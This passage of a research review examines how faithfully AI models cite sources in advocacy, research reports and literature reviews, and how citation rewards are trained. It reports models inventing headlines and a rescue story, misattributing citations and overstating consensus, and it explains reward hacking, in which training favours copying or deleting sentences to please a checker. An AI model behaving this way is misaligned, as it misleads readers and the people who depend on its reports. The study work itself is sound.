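How far do these numbers apply to an op-ed or a policy brief? The checker compared each claim with whatever a web search turned up, and never with a source that the model had cited. A claim could pass that test and still misrepresent the page beside it in a brief. It could also fail the test even though the page really does make the mistake. The format differs as well. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting, which is closer to an article, but the accuracy figures come from the conversations. (Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5.)

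The reliability of the model used as a checker is also somewhat uncertain. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, which is good agreement, but all 198 messages they scored came from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Nobody tested whether the agreement holds for the later, fact-heavy conversations in which accuracy dropped.

Still, the same pressure could damage citations. Suppose a model needs twenty facts for a brief and its search has turned up ten. The other ten must come from its training, or from claiming more than the pages it found support. If a later step then looks for a source for each sentence, it will find pages on the right subject that may not support what the sentence says.

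### Answers that follow the question

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues come closer to studying cited advocacy, because the systems they audited list sources and some of their questions invite an argument. They put 303 questions to nine systems and reported the results as of August 27, 2025. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied 135 of the questions. The other 168 came from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that presents both sides of public controversies. These questions lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which asks for only one side's arguments even if the user didn't intend that.

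The table shows the five deep research agents. The second column counts answers that were both one-sided and written in the most confident tone. The last two columns use the measures from the cycle-lane example.

| System | One-sided | One-sided and very confident | Unsupported share | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
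| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% or 40.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

These one-sided rates are high, given that an answer needs only one opposing statement to pass the test. Nearly all of Copilot's answers to slanted questions took one side, yet none sounded very sure, so cautious wording is a poor sign of balance.

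Longer research seemed to help GPT-5. With ordinary web search, it gave one-sided answers 69.7% of the time, and its citation accuracy was 31.4%.

The audit also includes a pair of opposite questions. GPT-5 Deep Research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not. The second answer reported that bottled water has the lowest environmental footprint of all packaged drinks, and that one university's plastic bottle waste rose by 8.5% after a ban, as students bought other drinks. Both statements may match their sources, but the footprint comparison leaves out tap water, which supporters of a ban want people to drink instead, and the waste figure comes from a single campus. Checking individual citations would not catch either problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give this pair as an illustration and do not count how often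 reversing a question reverses the answer.

The citation figures need more caution. They pool the slanted questions with the expert ones, so they can't be used to tell whether systems cite less accurately when a question is slanted. Gemini's citation accuracy is also 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text, and the abstract's range of 40–80% fits the lower figure.

The figures in Perplexity's row are hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about 30 statements, of which 22.5%, or roughly seven, addressed the question. If 97.5% of those had no support, only about one answer in six contained a relevant, supported statement. Yet the average answer had about six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of them pointed to a source that supports the statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant, although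 the instructions to the judging model described sentences with citations as almost always relevant. Multiplying averages gives only rough estimates, but the gap here is wide.

GPT-5's results are good but oddly uniform, which may be a coincidence. Its share of relevant statements, its citation thoroughness and the share of its sources that its statements needed are all exactly 87.5%, and its unsupported share is the remaining 12.5%.

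The audit's software failed to open about 15% of the web pages, often because of a paywall, and the audit left those pages out, so a statement that relied on one of them would look unsupported. The model that judged support also agreed only moderately with people, with the correlation of 0.62 mentioned earlier. The one-sided rates come from a different judgement and are more useful here. All the figures describe products from August 2025, so they are a poor guide to how today's versions rank.

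### A friendlier tone toward sources

Advocates also have to cite work they disagree with. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle disagreement in academic writing.

Researchers took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025 and removed sentences that cited other work, one at a time, producing 63,944 passages. They gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap. Each model wrote a sentence to fill the gap, citing the same number of papers as the original but choosing them itself. Another model labelled the human and machine sentences as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning it. The "contrasting" label covers both disagreement and claims to have improved on a rival method.

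Human authors wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, while the six models did so 10.7% to 17.2% of the time. Humans wrote supporting citations 21% of the time. Five of the models did so more often, with GPT-5.1 highest at 41%. When the human sentence was contrasting, the models replaced it with a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, but they replaced supporting sentences with contrasting ones in only 3.6% to 7.6%.

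Those switches do not show that a model will read a critical study and report it as a supportive one. The models had neither the criticism they replaced nor the cited paper, and were only predicting what belonged in a gap. Some of the imbalance also follows from the totals alone, because a model that writes few contrasting sentences anywhere will rarely put one where a human wrote a supporting sentence.

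The totals are more reliable. A second judging model classified even fewer citations in the machine text as contrasting, between 5% and 10%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed its friendlier tone, so a lack of real papers to disagree with doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap was also wide in discussion sections, where researchers argue about what their results mean. Humans wrote contrasting citations more often there than in the average section, while all six models wrote them less often there than in their own average section.

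Nobody had asked these models to persuade. If they write the same way in a policy brief, the brief could present a disputed study as settled even if the request for one-sidedness had no effect. But the sample covers only one research field, which has its own conventions, and nobody has run the same test on op-eds or legal filings.

### Real newspapers, invented headlines

One experiment, in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), did combine sources with an explicit request to persuade. The researchers gave three models 12 statements about American politics and told them whether each was true or false. One false statement was that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of all cars on American roads. The model first had to prove or disprove the statement using ten named news outlets, and to give headlines. It then summarized the facts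 it had given to "effectively persuade an individual". The researchers ran each statement 160 times on each model.

They then searched a news index for each cited outlet and headline, and compared the model's headline with the ten closest results. Moderately similar wording was enough for a match, yet 3,990 of the 4,096 citations from GPT-4o mini matched nothing, as did 1,795 of 1,805 from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 322 of 344 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini's total is small because it usually left out the outlet or the headline. That is a better failure than inventing a headline, because readers can see that a reference is missing, whereas a fake headline attributed to a real newspaper gains credibility from the newspaper's reputation.

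GPT-4o mini and Claude also named the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN far more often than Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner, although the list of outlets balanced left and right.

The models invented the headlines in the first step, before the request to persuade, so that request can't have caused the inventions. The experiment also had no neutral version for comparison. The models were small and dated from 2024, and the paper describes no search tool. A search would probably have prevented most of the inventions, as with the materials-science citations in the previous section. Some of the headlines may also have been real, since an index can miss articles that exist. The experiment does show how dividing work into steps can pass fabrication along. The second step started with facts that the first had attributed to stories nobody could find, and its only task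 was to make them convincing.

### Arguing first and finding the facts later

In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) examined the tension between evidence and rhetoric in AI-written counter-arguments. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and paired each post with passages from Wikipedia and four large news organizations. They then asked GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Koala, models that are now long out of date, to write counter-arguments using those passages. In separate versions of the prompt, they requested a convincing argument from the evidence, questions that would draw the reader in, and facts and statistics with references.

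In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 was asked to argue against a post that the evidence favoured. The post said that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should sign a form accepting responsibility if the child dies. One passage of evidence gave the share of American parents who obtain exemptions, about 1%. The other described the fear that unvaccinated children put themselves and others at risk, which supports the post. GPT-3.5 used neither passage in the extracts that the paper prints, and even the version that was supposed to cite facts opened with personal freedom and parents' rights. PaLM 2 argued for the post instead of against it in about 10% of cases.

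To measure how the counter-arguments used evidence, Verma and colleagues compared the wording and general meaning of each one with those of the passages. The meanings matched closely but the wording overlapped much less, which they took as a sign of good paraphrasing. But such scores can't separate faithful use from distortion, since "the drug cut deaths" and "the drug may have cut deaths" would score almost the same.

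The paper is also unclear about whether readers like evidence. According to its abstract, people preferred the question-asking style to the evidence-based one, but the average rankings show the opposite. GPT-3.5's evidence-based arguments had an average rank of 2.56 and its question-asking ones 2.93, where lower is better. Arguments written by people ranked better than both, averaging 2.19 and 2.24.

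In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct a chatbot's factual errors while keeping it persuasive. They had noticed that a chatbot raising money for Save the Children would invent a story about a girl called Maria whom the charity had rescued from poverty. An ordinary fact-checking step would delete the story and leave a duller appeal. Their system, PersuaBot, identifies the purpose the story served in the appeal.

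The system first has a language model write a reply in the usual way. It then splits the reply into sections, labels each with its purpose, such as "tell an impact story", and checks the claims in each against a collection of documents. When a claim fails, the system searches for something real that would serve the same purpose. In place of Maria, for example, it found Maha and Maya, two sisters in Yemen who had been injured by a landmine and helped by the charity. If the search finds nothing suitable, the system drops that part of the argument. Finally, it rewrites the whole reply around the facts it has.

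In a test with 160 people, 40 for each of four chatbots, 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims passed fact-checking, compared with 76.1% for plain GPT-3.5 and 88.8% for a chatbot built mainly for factual accuracy. People rated PersuaBot's persuasiveness at 3.9 out of 5, GPT-3.5's at 3.5 and the factual chatbot's at 3.1. With so few people per group, PersuaBot's lead over GPT-3.5 in persuasiveness could be due to chance, and the two were about equally persuasive in simulated conversations. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because it also appeared in every simulated setting.

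The factual chatbot sometimes removed an unsupported claim, had too little material left, and made up something new to keep the appeal going. Deleting a bad claim does not help much if the model replaces it with another. Furumai and colleagues also report that accuracy tended to fall when the simulated user was sceptical. For plain GPT-3.5 asking for donations, it fell from 79.2% to 64.4%. However, across three tasks, the two plain models were less accurate with sceptical users in only three of six comparisons, so this is weak evidence that resistance makes models less accurate.

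PersuaBot chooses its argument before it looks for a source, an order that leads other systems to attach unsuitable citations. Unlike them, it then changes the sentence to fit what it finds. This deals with unsupported claims but not with selective evidence, and it may make selection worse, since a search for inspiring stories of rescued children will not return an audit of the charity's failures. The documents for the donation task came from Save the Children's own website, so "checked out" means that the charity's website supports the claim. An advocate who wanted independent evidence would need a different collection of documents.

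### Does permission to argue cover misdescribing a source?

A model that writes advocacy has to make claims it would not offer as its own opinion, and developers allow this. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI intends the models in its products to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Do not lie" among the rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Together, these suggest that a model may write the case for one side when a user wants it, but should not push a side of its own.

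Neither rule mentions citations, so applying them to a misrepresented source takes some interpretation. In the cycle-lane brief, "Protected cycle lanes increase shop takings" is a contestable claim, which readers expect in a campaign leaflet. Citing the traders' survey adds a second claim, about what the survey found, and that claim is false because the survey could not separate the effect of the lane from that of the repaving. Permission to take the campaign's side covers the argument, but it is hard to see how it could cover the description of the survey, which is the same document whichever side cites it. Similarly, lawyers may argue for a client whose case they doubt, but they may not misquote a precedent to the court.

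Omission is the harder case. Suppose the brief reported only that takings rose 6% in the year after the lane opened. A narrow ban on lying would allow this because it is accurate, but a ban on misleading people would not, because the missing sentence about the repaving changes what the figure means. Most of the misrepresentation in advocacy is probably of this accurate but misleading kind, and a developer who wanted to prevent it would need a rule about the limits that a source puts on its own findings.

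It also matters whom the rule protects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that settles which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers who build on its models and users conflict. The reader of an op-ed gives no instructions and takes no part in the conversation. A user whom a chatbot misleads may complain, but a user who asks for a stretched citation and gets one has what they wanted, and the reader is the one misled.

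Even a perfectly worded rule against lying would not prevent unintentional errors. OpenAI released the more persuasive version of GPT-4o in March 2025, a month after it published the revised Model Spec. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, 38% of that version's claims were still inaccurate when its instructions called for facts.

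## How often cited claims go beyond their sources

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether claims were true, whereas most of the audits below test whether the cited page supports the claim. The audits cover answers to questions, research reports and literature reviews, but not persuasive writing.

### The first measurements

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang asked people to check answers from four search engines that reply in prose with citations, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. A sentence with no citation counted as unsupported, which helps explain why the first figure is lower.

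Gao, Yen and colleagues published the ALCE benchmark the same year, replacing the human judges with a model that tests whether one text follows from another. ALCE's citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations when read together. Its citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation doesn't count toward precision if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence just as well without it.

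Citation accuracy and citation thoroughness, the measures in the cycle-lane example, differ from ALCE's measures when a sentence needs several sources or has more than it needs. Suppose the brief had said that weekday cycle trips rose to 1,560 while injuries fell to 9, and had cited both the traffic count and the road-safety bulletin, each of which gives only one of the figures. ALCE would give the sentence full marks because the two sources together support it. Citation accuracy compares each source with the whole sentence, so a strict judge would mark both citations wrong. Thoroughness also penalizes a text for leaving out a second source that supports the sentence, whereas ALCE's recall requires only enough citations to support it.

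Wu and colleagues (2025) audited medical answers with SourceCheckup, a system that splits each answer into statements and compares them with the sources the model gave. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* For seven models, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. In the preprint of Wu and colleagues' study, the model that checked the sources agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

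### Three-quarters of a million citations

In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues gave ten models the titles of 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The questions came from 28 sites, including ones on law, politics, medicine and personal finance. All ten models could search the web, and the prompt did not tell them how to cite. The researchers collected the answers between 26 March and 9 April 2026 and downloaded the cited pages. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare each citing passage with the page it cited. The resulting dataset, CITETRACE, contains verdicts on 761,495 citations.

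| Verdict | What the judging model found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes a weaker, narrower or less certain claim | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related material but does not make this claim in this context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The page does not make the claim at all | 24.5% |

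The paper's headline figure, that 30.6% of citations distort their sources, is the sum of the last two rows. It leaves out overstatements and contradictions. With those included, 38.8% of citations fell short of full support. About one citation in four was "fabricated", meaning that the cited page exists but does not contain the claim. Overstatement accounted for one in fourteen. The judging model's instructions may have lowered that share, because they called for "supported" when a claim's additions to the source were minor. The model's labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.5% of a test sample of 200 citations.

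The combined rate of misattributed and fabricated claims ranged from 12.9% for Anthropic's two models to 43.8% for OpenAI's two. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers extracted the claims. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which can include a sentence the citation was never meant to cover. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text". In Anthropic's system, a field of that name holds an extract from the source, not the model's own sentence. If the researchers compared that extract with the page, they were comparing the source with its own text. One of their examples fits this explanation, because Claude Haiku's "cited sentence" about exercising after giving blood repeats a fitness company's blog almost word for word. The rate across the four companies other than Anthropic is about 36%.

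Seo and colleagues also attribute 88% of the variance in the ten models' average faithfulness to the company behind each model. But they estimate that knowing which model wrote an answer explains only about 9% of the variation among individual citations, so knowing the company does little to help a reader judge whether a particular citation is sound.

Even a claim that matches its source can rest on a poor one. The researchers made a table of which kinds of source suit each subject and had specialists check it. By that table, 27.1% of citations went to unsuitable kinds of source, rising to 38.3% when the page was about medicine, law or finance. Half of all citations went to blogs, social media and company websites, and 8.8% went to research papers. The table would still miss some problems in advocacy because it puts accredited nonprofits in the same top category as government agencies. A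 campaign group's own website could therefore count as an ideal source on a point of law.

### Working links and missing facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. A program paired each sentence of a report with its citations, then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether the page supported the facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 54%. GPT-5.4 also scored lower than GPT-5.2, so newer releases were not reliably better.

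The test's design may explain part of the gap between relevance and factual support. The model that judged relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, and the paper does not say whether the fact-checking model received more. If not, any figure further down the page would have been missed even when the opening matched the topic, which would produce this pattern of relevant pages with missing facts. Claims also failed when the fact-checking model was merely uncertain. When a passage ended with a citation, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the writing model had added as its own comment. The researchers calibrated the fact-checking model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not report how often it agreed with people.

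Each model's results may also come from only 30 questions, rather than the 130 the paper describes. The share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and no whole number out of 130 gives those percentages.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, two of the models could make. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the facts.

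| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the models kept citing pages on the right subject. The researchers conclude that too much material makes it harder for a model to get its facts right. That is plausible, but the top row is unreliable because the paper does not give the number of citations behind each score, and 78.6% and 80.0% could come from as few as 14 and 5. GPT-5.4's score also fell mainly at the two ends of the range, with a drop of only about nine points between 10 and 100 calls.

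The rule about closing citations may also have lowered the scores of longer reports. If a model that searches more also writes more uncited sentences before each citation, its score would fall even if its citing habits had not changed. A shortened page is a less likely explanation for the decline, unless deeper searches turn up longer documents. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's citations were instead far more accurate in deep research than in ordinary search. Claude's decline from 74% to 58% between 10 and 150 calls is the better evidence that extra searching can hurt, because it is gradual and does not rely on the top row.

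### When the tools have every article

Al Kalbani and colleagues started with a published, human-written review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a flow of warm, dry air linked to severe storms in western Europe. In July and August 2026, they gave PDFs of all 102 articles to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM. The tools had every source in full, so missing or shortened pages can't explain any errors. The models are the newest in any of the audits here, and none of the audits covers a model released since August 2026.

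Each tool first built a table with a supporting quotation for each article. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude's appeared word for word in the articles, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101. However, fewer than half of NotebookLM's exact quotations were on the page it named.

The tools were much worse at judging how an article used the term. The human review classed 84 of the articles as mentioning the plume only in passing. Claude classed 34 of those as substantial treatments, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66. A text based on those tables would overstate how much research exists on the subject, even though every entry was backed by a real quotation.

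When the three tools wrote up the literature, they also described the areas of agreement among researchers more confidently than the articles justified, although the prompt told them not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus". It also used two direct quotations, both with errors. It attributed one of them to an article, but a referee had written the sentence about the manuscript. The two expert reviewers otherwise found the texts largely accurate, with average accuracy ratings between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5. One text described the plume as moist, although the original definition makes it dry. Several of the articles make the same mistake, so checking the text against them would not reveal it.

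The test covered one topic, with one run per tool, and one of the two reviewers had led the human review used as the answer key. Still, the tools overstated both the amount of research and the agreement within it, even though nobody had asked them to persuade. A policy brief that says "a large body of research agrees" makes claims about both.

In a separate search test, five tools together found only 57 of the 102 articles they were searching for. A university library login raised the number Codex found from 42 to 82 and the number Claude Code found from 15 to 79. A campaign without library access would be summarizing only the research its tool could reach.

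### How often people misreport a source

Human authors misreport sources too, so the AI figures need a human baseline. Baethge and Jergas's (2025) meta-analysis of medical papers found errors in about 17% of quotations (including paraphrases), and roughly half of the errors were major. That is lower than the 25.4% in the review from the first section. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) cites similar figures from other research, including a study of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, where about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited research entirely.

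Chen and colleagues measured faithfulness on a much larger scale, using about 13 million sentences that report a finding from another paper. They matched each with the most similar sentence about results or conclusions in that paper, and a model scored how closely the two agreed, from 1 to 5. The scores are useful for comparing groups of citations, but they are not an error rate. Authors reported a study more faithfully when it was recent, close to their own field or free to read.

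The researchers also found a "telephone effect". Authors who cited both an original study and a later paper that had cited it reported the original less faithfully, and their accounts tended to be less faithful the further the later paper's account departed from the original. A research agent that reads a news story about a study and then cites the study could do the same, although the researchers did not examine AI.

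A short letter from 1980 reported drug abuse in 4 of 11,882 hospital patients who had received opioids and had no history of dependence. By 2017, other papers had cited the letter more than 600 times, and fewer than 20% of those citations mentioned the hospital setting. One author wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction causation". People cited the letter as evidence that doctors could safely prescribe opioids, which contributed to the opioid epidemic. They misrepresented it without any help from AI, by leaving out that the patients were in hospital.

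These human rates are lower than the 38.8% in CITETRACE, but the comparison is rough because the methods differ. Most of the studies of human authors used people who read the cited paper and penalized missing nuance, whereas CITETRACE used a small model instructed to be lenient about minor additions. None of the citation audits covered here applied the same standard to both human and AI writing.

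Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, applied the same standard to AI-written and human-written articles, although they checked facts, not citations. They ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through the detector Pangram, then checked 100 that it labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and in 5 of the others. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. Part of the difference may come from the newspapers, because AI use was more common at smaller papers, which may have fewer editors. The labels also depend on a detector whose maker employs some of the paper's authors.

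Pangram flagged AI text in 4.56% of opinion pieces at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between June and September 2025, compared with 0.71% of news articles. Guest authors such as politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%. But 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text, whereas the 41 faulty articles came from a sample of news labelled as entirely AI-generated. Russell and colleagues report no factual check of the opinion pieces, so the 41% figure can't be applied to op-eds.

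### References to works that do not exist

Fabricated citations are a separate problem and seem to be much rarer in published research than misrepresented sources. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases and Google Scholar for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match because of typing errors or obscure publications, so the researchers counted only the rise in unmatched titles above the level before chatbots became common.

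By August 2025, that excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers not yet peer reviewed, and 0.39% on arXiv, its counterpart for physics, mathematics and computing. It was 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central. The highest rate, 1.91%, was on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences and so is the closest of the four to policy writing. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimate 146,932 non-existent references in these four collections for 2025.

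The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, so a few careless authors do not explain the total. Most of the other references in these papers were real. Peer review removed few of the invented ones. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of them were still there in the published versions.

Zhao and colleagues also cite experiments in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. The far lower rates in published papers suggest that authors find most references themselves, use tools that search, or check what a model gives them. Because the method examines only titles, it can't show whether they also checked what their real sources said.

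### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Sentences | Citations do not fully support the sentence, or there are none | 48.5% |
| Wu and colleagues (seven models) | Whole responses | Sources fail to support some part | 50–90% |
| Wu and colleagues (GPT-4o with search) | Statements | Sources do not support the statement | About 30% |
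| Seo and colleagues | Citations | Claim misattributed or not on the page | 30.6% |
| Onweller and colleagues (11 leading models) | Sentence-citation pairs | Facts contradicted, absent or uncertain | 23–61% |

Failure rates are higher when counted per response than per citation, because one response can contain many citations. In CITETRACE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged about 13 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one failure. The paper's abstract says that up to 96% of "users" encounter at least one misleading citation. That figure is actually the share of responses with a failure from a single model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, and it counts unsuitable sources as failures too. CITETRACE also wrongly describes the 51.5% from Liu, Zhang and Liang as a share of "cited statements", although that figure included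 sentences without citations.

The measured rate depends as much on how strictly support is judged as on the unit counted. One of CITETRACE's examples of a fabricated claim comes from GPT-5, which wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Seo and colleagues searched the page for "99.4%" and did not find it. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which works out to 99.4% surviving. Under the scheme Sarkar and colleagues propose, the claim is a deduction. A careful reader might want to see the calculation, but would probably accept that the page supports the claim.

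Judges also differ on sentences that a source supports only in part. Suppose a brief says that cycling rose on Harbour Street, "where the lane opened in May", and the cited traffic count shows the rise but doesn't give the month. CITETRACE instructed its judge to go by the main claim, so that judge would probably pass the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* required its fact-checking model to check dates and to fail claims containing facts missing from the source, so it would probably fail the sentence.

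Unreadable pages can raise or lower the measured rate. Seo and colleagues could not retrieve the pages for 36.8% of citations and dropped those citations from the count. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, such pages made statements look unsupported. CITETRACE also cut pages at 50,000 characters, or about 8,000 words, which is enough for most web articles but not for a long report. Its researchers call their rates lower bounds because forums and blogs were the hardest pages to retrieve. That argument may hold for the suitability of sources, but it doesn't show that models misreport forums and blogs more than other pages. Cutting pages short also tends to increase the number of failures counted.

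In CITETRACE, the subject of the question explained only about 0.2% of the variation in faithfulness. But the comparison used six broad categories and grouped politics with bicycles and travel, so it would hide any extra trouble that models have with contested political questions.

### What carries over to advocacy

At CITETRACE's rates, a research agent's unchecked policy brief with 20 citations would have about six citations to pages that do not contain the claim, and one or two more that overstate what is on the page. The results could be worse if a request for a one-sided case leads the model to stretch its sources, or better if a campaign's staff know the evidence and correct the draft. Invented references are less common in print than in experiments with models, which suggests that human involvement helps, but the newspaper audit still found many errors in articles that someone had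 chosen to publish.

Briefs also rely on government reports, court rulings and think-tank papers, which are often long PDFs. CITETRACE, the largest audit, excluded PDFs because its software could not read them, and they made up about a quarter of the citations it lost. The test with 102 articles is a closer guide for a campaign that gives a model a folder of reports and asks for a brief. The quotations in that test were nearly all accurate, but the tools made errors in describing how much research there was and how far its findings agreed.

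## Training models to cite faithfully

Developers can try to lower these error rates by training models to handle sources better. The studies below trained models to answer questions, write research reports or find papers, but none trained a model on persuasive writing.

Early work relied on human judges. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote what it found, was trained partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its developers warned that this could teach a model to pick sources that judges find convincing, even when they don't reflect the evidence fairly. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with word-for-word quotations, so that judges could check them without reading a whole page. Human judgements are slow and expensive, and later researchers mostly replaced them with a checker, a model that assesses whether a source supports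 a claim. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), Huang and colleagues separately rewarded correct answers, sentences that their citations support, and citations that are relevant to their sentence.

### How a support reward works

In reinforcement learning with a support reward, the model writes several answers to the same question from the same passages. The checker checks each sentence, and an answer's reward is the share of its sentences that pass. Training then makes the wording of the higher-scoring answers a little more likely and the wording of the others a little less likely.

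Suppose a model writes two drafts about the Harbour Street cycle lane. Draft 1 has two accurate sentences in the model's own words and a third copied from the traders' survey. The checker accepts all three, so the reward is 1. Draft 2 also has two accurate sentences in the model's own words, but the checker rejects its third, "Protected cycle lanes increase shop takings", so the reward is 0.67.

The usual method, GRPO, gives each draft an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Here the average is 0.83, and the advantages are +1 for Draft 1 and −1 for Draft 2. Every word in a draft receives the draft's advantage, so training makes the copied sentence in Draft 1 more likely and the two good sentences in Draft 2 less likely. Deleting the bad sentence from Draft 2 would have raised its reward to 1.

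This procedure gives the model no information about why an answer scored well, so if copying or writing less raises the score, training reinforces that too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the main difficulty with training models to cite.

### The citation reward in DR Tulu

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a deep research agent partly on the quality of its citations. They first had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, imitate about 16,000 research sessions, most of them by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning, with a main reward based on a checklist that another model wrote for each question. The citation reward was one of three smaller rewards added to it.

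The citation reward has two parts:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that resolve

A citation resolves if its identifier belongs to a passage the search returned, so this part of the formula discourages fabricated citations. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which a judging model scores for each claim. Recall is 1 if the cited passages together fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if the passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't, which is a much easier test than the name suggests. A claim without a citation gets an F1 of 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does. The formula averages F1 over all the claims.

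A report with an average F1 of 0.5 and no broken citations earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70. The table shows what a report would earn if all its claims were of the same kind and none of its citations were broken.

| The cited passage | Recall | Precision | F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partly supports the claim | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
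| Is relevant but doesn't support the claim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The 0.40 in the last row does little harm by itself, because training compares reports with one another and all three rows include it. The gaps between the rows matter more. Going from no support to partial support adds 0.40, while going from partial to full support adds only 0.20. A judge would probably class many overstatements as partly supported, so the reward does the least to discourage the error that readers find hardest to notice.

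On a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 between the imitation stage and the end of reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. A different model judged the benchmark, which makes it less likely that DR Tulu had only learned to score well with the judge used in training. OpenAI's deep research product scored 77.4 for precision and 43.1 for recall, but the comparison is uneven because DR Tulu cites particular passages, whereas OpenAI's product gives only web addresses, so the researchers had to download the pages and use their text as the evidence.

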